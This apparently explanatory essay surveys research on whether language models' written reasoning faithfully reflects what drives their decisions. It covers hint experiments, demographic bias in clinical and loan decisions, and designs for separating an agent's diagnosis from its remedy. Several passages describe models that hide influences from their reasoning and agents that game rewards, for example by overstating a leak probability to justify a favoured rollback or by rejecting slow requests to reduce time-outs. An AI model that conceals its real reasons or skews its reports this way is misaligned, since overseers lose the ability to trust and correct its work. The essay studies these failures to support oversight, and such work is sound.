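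*Counterfactual auditing* is the usual name for paired tests like these. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) removes random variation by making each model always choose its most likely next word, but an irrelevant phrase can still change the answer.

In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave three models 705 dental X-rays and varied only the race and sex in the accompanying text. They also ran two versions without this information, one with the fields marked "Not stated" and one with the fields removed. GPT-5.4's stated confidence differed between those two versions for more than half of the X-rays (369). Its confidence changed in 45.6% of comparisons when the researchers filled in a race and sex, which by itself is no evidence that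 race or sex mattered. The average differences between groups are better evidence. Some were systematic, but all were smaller than 6% of the distance between neighbouring categories, such as a "good" and a "fair" outlook.

The shop could guard against this by adding a third version of each case that changes something meaningless, such as the customer's order number.

### Which influences are legitimate

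A direct effect of 10 points isn't necessarily a fault. A patient's preference or a spending limit may properly influence the remedy, as long as the agent lists it in the part of the record that explains the choice.

Membership is less clear-cut, because the shop may want to give premium members priority. If it does, the agent may consider membership but should have declared it. If the shop has no such policy, declaring the influence would make it easier to find but wouldn't make it acceptable. The same is true of influence from a customer's religion or ethnicity. The test doesn't show which influences are acceptable, so the shop should write down which factors may count before anyone sees the results.

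*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) likewise uses "bias" for any factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions, and leaves open whether it is unfair. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 2,500 made-up loan applications, each in two versions that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed between versions, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in the first version and as outweighed by good credit in the second, and either reason would have seemed ordinary to someone who read only that decision.

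Because a separate model proposes the factors to test, this method can find influences that no reviewer thought of. In tests of seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, it found that English proficiency and formal writing affected the outcome, as did race and gender. In hiring, QwQ-32B favoured candidates with better Spanish by 4 points without citing it, though that preference might be reasonable for some jobs. The individual effects are less certain than the overall pattern, since about a third of them have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

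### Hint experiments

Researchers have learned much of what they know about undeclared influences by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model's explanation cites it. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions in which the right answer was always in the same position. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the pattern never appeared in their explanations.

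*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. Over 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer to the suggested one 10,276 times, leaving aside a sixth hint that only reordered the options. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size predicted almost nothing. The kind of hint mattered more:

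| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data in the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

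The models least often disclosed hints that appealed to consistency or authority. For the payment agent, the equivalents would be a log of its own last repair and a senior engineer's guess in the ticket, both common in real incidents.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers score the reasoning. Under a second scoring method, Young's overall figure was 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its 2025 result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. The design can also make models look less faithful than they are. Young compared one run with the hint to one run without it, so some answers may have changed by chance, and a model would then count as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint it hadn't used. Barez and colleagues cite a similar warning that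 hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

Young's most useful result for designers is that a rough keyword search found the acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The gap may arise because short final answers leave most things out, though Young takes it as a sign that models suppress what they know. A diagnosis record is also a short text that follows longer reasoning, so the shop should store the reasoning as well and check it when a paired test finds a direct effect that the record doesn't explain.

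### One cancer, two operations

In medicine, the recommended treatment can change with the patient's race even when the diagnosis stays the same. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* (Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to act as a medical reviewer for an insurer with limited resources. Every patient had the same tongue cancer at the same stage and needed part of the tongue removed. The model had to approve one of two ways to repair it. A flap of tissue from the forearm restores more of the tongue's bulk, which helps with speech and swallowing, but the operation is longer and more expensive. A thin skin graft is cheaper and heals faster.

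The researchers left out the tumour details that surgeons would use to choose between the two, so that either was defensible. They told the model to be unbiased and to explain its choice briefly. The table shows how often it approved the flap:

| Patient | Woman, 30 | Man, 30 | Woman, 60 | Man, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 71% | 73% | 38% | 48% |
| White | 54% | 60% | 43% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 37% | 36% | 28% | 38% |
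| Black | 36% | 30% | 34% | 44% |

The paper reports 100 runs for each figure, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. Most of the racial differences among the 30-year-olds are larger than that, but most of those among the 60-year-olds are not.

The model's explanations sometimes mentioned age but consistently left out race and sex. They typically justified the flap by its better results and the graft by its faster recovery or lower cost to the insurer. For patients who smoked or drank, the explanations cited poor wound healing as a reason for the graft in some runs and for the flap in others.

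Wu and colleagues then added the expected size and position of the wound, along with a statement that the flap should give better function. Approval rose to 99–100% for every combination of age, sex and race. This fits the idea that a sufficient diagnosis leaves less room for a bypass, but the researchers had also told the model which operation worked better, so the wound details may not explain the whole increase. Even then, the model approved the flap for only 60% of patients who had used illegal drugs, compared with 100% of those with no history of drugs, alcohol or smoking. Some of that difference might be medically justified, but the model often cited doubts about whether drug users would follow instructions after surgery.

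Other parts of the study are less convincing. According to the text, wealthy Asian patients had an advantage over other groups, but in the results table their approval rate is 40%, compared with 57% for wealthy Black patients. The 19,900 requests are also far more than 100 for each of the 38 patient profiles. They equal exactly 100 for each possible pair of profiles within the study's four comparisons, so the model may have judged patients side by side, which would have made their differences more obvious.

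*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested four models on ten psychiatric cases and found that they often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was African American, while their diagnoses barely changed. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample was small and two psychologists scored the 120 answers by judgement.

The influence can also show up mainly in the diagnosis. In the dental study by Saravi and colleagues, adding a race and sex changed 14.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's diagnoses but only 2.0% of its treatment plans. Claude recommended root canal treatment or something similar for 97.3% of the X-rays without demographic details, so its plans had little room to change. A test that held the diagnosis fixed would have missed the changes in diagnosis, so the shop should run its pairs twice, once with an inserted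 diagnosis and once letting the agent write its own.

It can also be hard in medicine to settle whether an influence is legitimate. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 emergency cases, each in 24 versions. Some models recommended hospital admission more often for homeless patients, which a doctor might defend if the patient had nowhere to recover. Some also recommended more advanced tests for high-income patients with the same symptoms, which is harder to defend.

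Results also vary between studies. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one set of emergency tests in which changing the patient's gender altered 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Another study it cites compared decisions with patients' outcomes and found harmful changes linked to homelessness and psychiatric history, but none linked to race, language or insurance. A hospital would need to test its own model on the kinds of cases it handles.

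### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) explains in general terms what paired tests and editing tests measure. It divides a decision into the prompt P, the written reasoning C and the answer A. If the reasoning is faithful, anything in the prompt that affects the answer should do so through the reasoning. The paper breaks this requirement into three properties.

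*Sufficiency* means that the reasoning contains enough to predict the answer. Formally, the conditional entropy H(A | C), which measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer A once the reasoning C is known, is low. If a record leaves a rollback and a restart equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If it makes a rollback 95% likely, the uncertainty is about 0.29 bits. A diagnosis is sufficient in a different sense if it determines which actions are acceptable, rather than which one the agent will take.

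*Completeness* means that once the reasoning C is known, the prompt P adds almost no information about the answer A, written I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. The agent that favours premium members fails this test, because someone who knew its diagnosis could still predict its action better by looking up the customer's membership.

*Necessity* means that the answer causally depends on the reasoning, which is what the editing test checks.

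An agent can have some of these properties without the others. The agent that restarts the service in every incident has sufficiency, because its action is perfectly predictable from its record, and completeness, because the rest of the case adds nothing, but it lacks necessity. Completeness is too strict when applied to the diagnosis alone, since a legitimate spending limit would count as a leak, so the shop should apply it to the whole record, including the part that explains the choice of remedy.

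Jia and colleagues also propose methods for measuring these properties without needing a new hint for every task. One method blocks the model's access to the prompt while it produces the answer and measures how much the answer's probabilities shift. Another calculates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's internal representation of each word, then compares the shares of that sensitivity that come from the prompt and from the reasoning.

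They checked the measures on two models, using science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and sensitivity measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful. But a measure of necessity that blocked access to the reasoning ranked the two models in the wrong order, and the measure that blocked access to the prompt became unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer. Ranking two models correctly is weak evidence that a measure works in general. The sensitivity calculation also requires the model's internal weights, which a company renting a closed model doesn't have. Such a company can still run paired cases on any agent that accepts an inserted diagnosis.

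### Whether written reasoning explains a decision

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning is not, on its own, an explanation of how it reached its answer. By their standard, an explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combine. They doubt that written reasoning can do this reliably, because a model processes information along many routes at once and text can follow only one. For example, researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly used a remembered pattern for adding numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits from column to column.

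They also think researchers often forget this. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning have methods or safety arguments that fail if the reasoning is unfaithful, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

Barez and colleagues argue that in important matters, others can check a person's account of a decision against documents and other evidence, whereas people often take a model's reasoning at face value. This is their reply to the objection that people can't fully account for their own decisions either. Training can also teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its real aims out of its reasoning.

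A stronger reply is that a reviewer only needs some sign of trouble, which incomplete reasoning often provides. If an agent planning something harmful has to work out the steps in writing, she may catch it even if the text omits much else. This is most plausible for difficult tasks, where Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended more on the reasoning. Barez and colleagues accept much of this and recommend that people keep using written reasoning for monitoring, but they reject treating it as sufficient evidence of how a decision came about.

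Another way to judge an explanation is to check whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' self-explanations do help, but includes a case where one was badly misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person's race from White to Black and marital status from never married to divorced, the model reversed its prediction, although the occupation was the same.

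The monitoring argument works best for influences that a model's explanations mention at least occasionally. Suppose the agent's explanations at the shop mentioned membership in only 12.4% of the decisions that membership affected, the same rate at which Claude's mentioned religion in the loan cases. A reviewer who read 20 such decisions would have about a 93% chance of seeing membership mentioned at least once, assuming each mention was independent. She could then investigate the habit, even though most of the individual records would show no sign of it. But GPT-4o's explanations in the tongue cancer study consistently left out race, so reading more of them wouldn't have helped. The difference appeared only when the researchers compared patients who had the same cancer.

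## Making the remedy depend on the diagnosis

If the shop's agent rolls back sooner for premium members, the shop can hide who reported the problem from the part of the agent that chooses the remedy. This requires splitting the agent into a diagnosis stage and a remedy stage, and deciding what information passes between them.

### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a single prompt that asks for a diagnosis and then a remedy. The model has access to the whole case throughout, so it can select the remedy directly from the logs. It may also select a remedy before it finishes writing the diagnosis.

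The shop can instead make two separate calls to the model and show the case to both. The first call finishes the diagnosis before the second begins, so the agent can't adjust the diagnosis to suit the remedy. The second call also doesn't include any plan the agent wrote during the first. But the agent can still read the logs in the second call and form its own view of what is wrong.

A stricter design gives the remedy stage only the diagnosis record. That stage can't base the remedy on a customer's membership unless the record somehow reveals it. It also lacks facts such as whether a rollback would corrupt saved orders, so the shop has to supply contraindications, preferences and limits on authority separately, for example through a program that checks a fixed list of facts.

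Finally, ordinary code can compute the remedy. A program might roll back whenever the probability of a leak is above 0.17 and the list of contraindications is empty. MYCIN's revised drug selection worked this way. In Li and colleagues' constructed cases, code that applied explicit rules to a model's factual answers corrected nearly all of JEV's errors.

| Arrangement | What the remedy stage sees | How a bypass can occur | What information is lost |
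|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | The case, the reasoning and the diagnosis | The model picks the remedy from the case, before or after it writes the diagnosis | None |
| Two calls that both see the case | The case and the finished diagnosis | The second call diagnoses the case again without saying so | Reasoning that the first call didn't pass on |
| Remedy stage sees only the record | The record and any facts the shop adds | The wording or numbers in the record carry extra information | Anything the first stage left out |
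| Fixed rule | The fields that the rule reads | None after the diagnosis, but the first stage can choose field values to get a particular remedy | Everything outside those fields, including situations nobody foresaw |

### Supervising the process

Hiding the case from the remedy stage is a small example of factored cognition, which means solving a task in small, separate steps. The research group Ought built much of its work on this idea. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) uses it to argue for supervising a system's process instead of its outcomes.

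In an outcome-based system, training adjusts all the parts together according to how good the final results are. In a process-based system, as Ought defines it, people can understand how the task divides into steps and supervise those steps directly. Ought gives the example of asking whether iron supplements would help someone. One step clarifies the question, another finds studies, and others check whether each study was randomised, whether its subjects resemble the person asking, and how likely it is to be biased. The last step combines the studies that pass. A reviewer can check any of these steps without repeating the rest.

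Ought gives two main reasons to prefer this. Outcomes may arrive too late to learn from, as with a thirty-year forecast, and a system trained on outcomes has an incentive to game the measurements. The first reason hardly applies to the payment page, where results arrive in minutes. The second does apply, because an agent rewarded for fewer time-outs could reject slow requests before they count as time-outs.

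Training on outcomes can also change what an intermediate step means. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. It has separate parts for representing the position, predicting how the position will change, and evaluating moves. Training adjusted these parts together to win games, so the part that seems to model the game need not describe it in a way people can read. If the shop trained both stages of its agent together to reduce time-outs, "overload" could likewise come to mean "add servers", regardless of traffic.

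Ought concedes that a system trained jointly as a whole will almost always score better on any single measure. This is why such systems replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Ought argues from incentives and offers no experiment showing how much auditability a process-based system gains or what it loses in exchange.

### What splitting the question gained and cost

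The best-known measurement comes from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which tested a 2023 model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The paper compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two ways of splitting a question into subquestions. In one, the model wrote and answered all the subquestions in a single context. In the other, factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate call that didn't include the original question. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model would give each band's founding date in a separate call, then compare the dates in a final one.

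| | Step by step | Subquestions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

With worked examples but no reasoning, the model got 79.7% right. Step-by-step reasoning raised this by 6.3 points and factored decomposition by only 2.1, but with factored decomposition the final answer depended much more on the written reasoning.

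The middle column separates the effect of the format from the effect of hiding the case. Writing subquestions in one context made the model more sensitive to mistakes in its reasoning, but also more likely to accept the user's wrong suggestion. Only the separate calls made it less likely to accept the suggestion. Even then, the model lost 9.2 points, probably because the calls that wrote the subquestions and gave the final answer could still see the original question. The three methods showed no clear difference on another test, in which the right answer in the worked examples was always "A".

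Some of the lost accuracy came from badly written subquestions. The model sometimes wrote ones that nobody could answer without the missing context, and then repeated them. The shop's agent might similarly write "Did memory climb after the release?" without specifying which release.

Some of a model's accuracy may be impossible to audit. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes a model that answers a question correctly when asked directly but fails when it follows a correct breakdown of the question, because it lacks the intermediate facts. This suggests that its direct answer came from a shortcut. A model can also have all the facts but answer incorrectly until someone gives it the breakdown.

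Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, point out that splitting a task doesn't remove every hidden influence, because each subquestion may contain one. They instead delete whatever the explanation doesn't mention. The model first answers the question and explains its answer. A second model lists the facts in the question and removes those the explanation doesn't credit. The first model then answers the shortened question in a new context.

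They tested this on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. For each fact, they compared how much it affected the answer with how often the explanation listed it as a reason. For Qwen3.5-9B, the method raised the correlation between the two from 0.27 to 0.87, while an instruction to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.48. A planted hint is easy to find and delete, so real cases would probably show a smaller gain. At the shop, the method would delete "premium member" but might leave an order history that reveals the membership. It could also delete a contraindication that was missing from the first explanation.

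### Extra information inside the diagnosis

A remedy stage that receives only the diagnosis may still get more information from it than a reviewer does. Researchers have studied this problem in *concept bottleneck models*, which classify images and other data in two steps. An encoder first predicts a set of concepts from the input, and a classifier then predicts the label from those concepts (*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, 2025). A model for bird photographs might predict "black wings" and "long beak" before it predicts the species. The design resembles a diagnosis stage followed by a remedy stage that has no access to the case.

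The concepts often carry more than their names suggest. If the encoder outputs 0.83 for "black wings" instead of a plain yes, the exact number can also hold a clue about the species, and the classifier can learn to read it. This is called *leakage*. Let C be the true concept, Ĉ the model's version of it, Y the label, and I the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as:

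I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

The model's version of the concept then contains more information about the label than the concept itself does. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) stresses that even accurate concepts can leak, so a reviewer who confirms that the wings are black won't notice anything wrong.

Suppose the shop trains both stages together, and the diagnosis stage starts writing 0.31 for a leak when a premium member complains and 0.30 when an ordinary customer does. No reviewer would query the difference, because both figures are reasonable, but the remedy stage could learn to roll back at once when it receives 0.31. The diagnosis stage could also signal the customer's status by choosing between two equally accurate phrases.

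One test for leakage is to scramble the concepts so that they lose their meaning. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on a set of images with ten categories. Another test is to replace the model's concepts with the true ones, which shouldn't make it less accurate. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied both tests and found strong leakage in an older design whose classifier reads exact numbers, but no sign of it in its own design. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that correcting a leaky model's concepts can make its answers worse because the corrected values carry only the intended meaning, without the extra information the classifier was using. A reviewer who corrected 0.31 to 0.30 would also remove that information.

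A low leakage score can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored 0.0017, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the others, because it predicted the label from the image and bypassed its concepts altogether.

Designers can reduce leakage by making the concepts coarser. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a "hard" version that passes on only yes or no for each concept. The shop could round its probabilities to the nearest tenth. But a leak probability of 0.16 would then become 0.2, which is above the threshold, and the shop would roll back when it shouldn't. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that restricting a classifier to the concepts can make it substantially less accurate. This usually means the concepts leave out something the task needs, as "overload" does when it doesn't distinguish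 customers from retries.

### Giving the last step to a program

In the editing experiments by Somov and colleagues, models often wrote a checklist or calculation that matched their answer but kept the answer when the researchers changed the checklist. The researchers then had eight of the models pass their checklist to a program that worked out the answer. They compared how often the answer matched the checklist before the edit with how often it matched both before and after. The gap fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. In fact-checking, it fell from as much as 63 points to 3 or less. Two small models still had gaps of 18 and 26 points in grading, probably because they had trouble copying the checklist in the required format.

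For most tasks, the paper concludes from this result that the models had been trying to follow the edited checklist but had trouble computing the answer from it. For predicting what code returns, it concludes that strong models had been ignoring the written calculation and working directly from the code. The experiment with the program can't show which explanation is right. The model only had to copy the text in front of it, so the gap would have closed whether the model had originally made arithmetic errors or ignored what was written.

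The results for models of different sizes are more informative. If models failed to follow edits because the computation was hard, larger models should follow them more often. If models were bypassing the checklist, larger ones might follow edits less often, because they are better at solving the task without it. The table shows the approximate share of cases in which a Qwen3 model followed the edit, among those in which its answer had matched its own checklist or calculation.

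| Task | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 39% | 74% | 83% | 82% | 88% | 84% |
| Fact-checking | 78% | 77% | 43% | 53% | 59% | 22% |
| Code | 50% | 33% | 55% | 41% | 36% | 22% |

Grading fits the first explanation, since the larger models were much better at counting the ticks. Code fits the second explanation, though the decline isn't steady. Fact-checking looks more like code than like grading.

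Somov and colleagues also told the models to treat the checklist as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. Across all twelve models, average consistency before and after the edit rose only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.48 in grading and from 0.46 to 0.51 in fact-checking. But in fact-checking, Qwen3-32B rose from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75. Better arithmetic can't explain these gains, so the two models could probably apply the rule all along but had given more weight to the claim itself. Qwen3-235B fell from 0.10 to 0.01, so a team can't rely on such an instruction without testing it on its own model.

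Using a program also tended to lower accuracy. Among the eleven smaller models, average accuracy in fact-checking was 82% with no checklist, 61% with one, and 52% when a program computed the verdict from it. Part of the drop from 61% to 52% came from models that called the program incorrectly. The rest probably came from wrong checklists, which the models could no longer override. Average accuracy also fell in the table and code tasks, and rose by only a point in grading. A fixed rule guarantees that the remedy follows the diagnosis even when the diagnosis is wrong, so the shop should check how good its agent's diagnoses are before adopting such a rule.

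### Training the model to use its diagnosis

If the remedies are too varied for a program to choose, the shop can train the model to rely more on its diagnosis. Somov and colleagues did this with preference training, in which two models learned to prefer responses that followed an edited checklist over responses that kept the original answer. Qwen3-8B's consistency before and after the edit rose from 0.52 to 0.73 in grading and from 0.30 to 0.37 on code. Llama-3.1 8B gained most on code, from 0.22 to 0.34.

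After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in fact-checking rose from 63% to 92%, and the share of its answers that matched its own checklist from 72% to 93%. But its consistency before and after the edit went from 0.31 to 0.29, so it followed edits no better than it had before training. A reviewer who tracked only accuracy and agreement with the checklist would have thought the training a great success.

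Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, combine training with a restriction on what the model can read. They add three kinds of example to ordinary training data:

- the same question with reasoning that leads to a different answer, which the model should then give;
- a question with a misleading addition, such as a professor's support for a wrong answer, but with the original reasoning and answer;
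- the reasoning and answer with the question removed.

On these examples, training adjusts only how the model gets from the reasoning to the answer, so the model doesn't learn to produce the false reasoning. When the trained model is in use, it has normal access to the question while it reasons. Once it starts its answer, the method blocks access to the question but not to the reasoning or any answer options.

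The team tested CASE on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. On easy science questions, Llama-3.1-8B changed 35.8% of its answers before CASE and 0.2% after it when the team changed the question but kept the reasoning. When the team replaced the reasoning with dots, the model changed 4.2% of its answers before CASE and 63.6% after it. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 92.2% to 94.4%. Across the twelve combinations of model and question set, CASE scored on average 37% higher than the best competing method on a combined measure of faithfulness, with about the same accuracy.

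Most of this improvement comes from the blocking. On the easy science questions, the combined score was 0.165 for the original Llama, 0.217 with the training alone, 0.627 with the blocking alone and 0.646 with both. Part of the blocking's gain on the test with dots is built into the test. A model that can see neither the question nor any reasoning has to guess from the options, so its answer will often change.

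CASE has the same weakness as a leaky concept bottleneck. The internal values that the model computes for each word of its reasoning can retain information from the question that the words don't express. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that blocking doesn't remove this information. They tried removing the question and letting the model answer from the written reasoning alone, which is closer to what a reviewer sees. Accuracy fell by about one point, and the combined score on easy science questions fell from 0.646 to 0.374. The model was therefore probably using something in the internal values that wasn't in the text.

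Their results on true-or-false questions support this suspicion. When the question was changed but the reasoning was kept, two of the three models changed more answers with CASE than without it. Llama changed 22.6% of its answers when the trained model had access to the whole question and 65.0% when the method blocked all of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model could no longer identify which statement to judge. But random guessing would change only about half the answers, so some information about the new question probably still reached the answer through the internal values. The shop can avoid this channel by making a separate call that receives only the text of the diagnosis record.

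Another approach is to accept that the case will influence the remedy and train the model to say so. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward explanations that let a second model predict what the first would do in a slightly different case. They add a cue to a question, such as the user's own opinion, and record the first model's answer with and without it. The second model reads the explanation the first model gave when the cue was present and predicts its answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its explanation to state the cue's influence, and training favours the rewritten version.

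In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and called it a minor matter. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and then gave the same answer as before. Her opinion still influenced the answer, but the influence was now visible in the response.

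On a set of logic questions, training raised the share of cue-changed answers that the second model detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Training also worked better than instructions, including instructions that described the test to the model in detail. Training reduced the model's accuracy by only one or two points, and one trained model improved on three sets of questions it hadn't trained on.

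The gains were much smaller outside this set-up. When the questions were changed in more varied ways, such as by asking about a different object, predictions improved by only about two points. On some question sets, this was because the answers had become more predictable, while the explanations were no more helpful. The method also worked poorly for cues against an answer. In Qwen3-235B, the score for detecting influence, which rewards catching real cases and penalises false alarms, rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. An agent at the shop might therefore learn to admit that an engineer's note made it roll back, but not that a similar note made it decide against a rollback.

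Declaring an influence is enough if the shop permits it. Otherwise, the shop should hide it from the remedy stage.

### Choosing the diagnosis for the sake of the action

These methods all make the remedy follow the diagnosis more closely or make other influences visible, but none stops an agent from choosing whichever diagnosis leads to the remedy it favours. Luo and colleagues raise a version of this problem for systems that write a program to compute their answer. The program always runs as written, but a hidden influence may have affected which program the model wrote.

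Suppose the shop has a fixed rule to roll back whenever the agent puts the probability of a leak above 0.17. An agent trained to end incidents quickly may learn that rollbacks end them quickly, and start writing 0.2 when the evidence supports 0.1. It would still pass the editing test, because the stated number determines the remedy. It would also pass any paired test in which the reviewer inserts the diagnosis herself.

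American hospitals have worked under a rule like this since the 1980s. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, pays them a fixed sum for most hospital stays, set by a formula based mainly on the patient's diagnoses and any operations. A hospital that records pneumonia with a major complication generally receives more than one that records pneumonia alone, even if the two patients cost the same to treat. The hospital can't change the formula, but its staff decide which diagnoses to enter, so it can collect more by recording a more serious condition than the patient has, a practice known as *upcoding*.

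Upcoding is hard to prove from the recorded diagnoses alone. The same formula gives hospitals a reason to record real complications they used to leave out, so an increase in serious diagnoses may partly reflect better records. An auditor has to compare the diagnosis with the patient's test results and notes. The agent's probability of 0.2 is even harder to challenge than a hospital's diagnosis, because no single incident can show that a probability was wrong.

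The shop's reviewer can look for the problem across many incidents. If she collects 50 records in which the agent put the probability of a leak at about 0.2, about 10 of those releases should have a leak. If only two do, the agent is overstating the risk. The overestimate doesn't reveal the agent's motive, since models often misjudge probabilities for other reasons.

She can test the motive more directly by changing only how much an unnecessary rollback costs the shop. On the mixed afternoon, the agent put the probability of a leak at 0.3. Raising the cost from $2,000 to $10,000 moves the threshold for a rollback from 0.17 to 0.5, but gives the agent no new information about the release, so its probability should stay near 0.3. If the probability repeatedly rises above 0.5 when she makes this change, but not when she reruns the case unchanged, the agent is adjusting its diagnosis to justify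 the rollback.

To prevent this, the shop could use a separate diagnostic stage that isn't given the costs or the threshold, and whose training doesn't reward it for the remedy that follows. Ought recommends this when it says that each component should improve at its own role. Training would then not reward the diagnostic stage for overstating a leak. But the separation has to cover the rewards as well as the work. In many hospitals, someone other than the treating doctor enters the diagnosis codes, but that person still works for the organisation that receives the payment.

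The diagnostic stage also needs a reward that doesn't depend on whether the remedy works, because otherwise the shop would also reward wrong diagnoses that happened to lead to a good result. Engineers would have to establish the true cause independently, for example by running the suspect release on a test server. They could do this for a random sample of incidents, including those in which nobody rolled back the release, so that the choice of remedy doesn't affect which diagnoses they check.

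Separation makes it harder to decide what the diagnosis should contain, because a stage without information about the remedies can't identify which details matter to them. The shop can handle this by building the important distinctions, such as the one between customers and retries, into the form beforehand. The diagnostic stage may still predict what will follow, since any model trained on text about software can infer that people roll back faulty releases. If earlier training biased it toward caution, that bias could still affect its diagnoses, so the reviewer should keep comparing them with the logs.

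Commercial pressure can also undo the separation. Suppose the engineers try five versions of the diagnostic stage and keep the one that loses the shop the fewest orders. They have then selected it for its effect on the remedy, even though they never trained it for that, and it may be the version that exaggerates leaks. To avoid this, they would have to choose the version with the most accurate diagnoses, even if another saved the shop more money.

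## Testing whether reviewers catch more errors

Even an agent that states its diagnosis honestly and acts on it may not help the shop's reviewer catch errors. She might use the diagnosis to find a mistake she would have missed, or she might find it convincing and approve one she would otherwise have questioned.

A randomised experiment could show which happens more often. The shop would collect past or staged incidents for which engineers had established the true cause and listed the acceptable remedies. In a known share of them, the agent would have chosen a wrong remedy. A random half of the reviewers would see only the action, and the rest would see the action with its diagnosis. Both groups would have the same logs and the same amount of time to approve or reject each action.

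The shop would have to count the right actions that reviewers rejected as well as the wrong ones, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The incidents should also cover all four combinations of right and wrong diagnosis and remedy, because a wrong diagnosis could lead a reviewer to reject a right remedy or to approve a wrong one that fits it. Each group would have to judge about 385 wrong actions for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share caught, and more if each reviewer judged many of them.

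None of the studies below makes exactly this comparison. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. That is a reason to show reviewers more than the action, but it doesn't show that they need a diagnosis. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either largely conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks.

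### Advice with and without reasons

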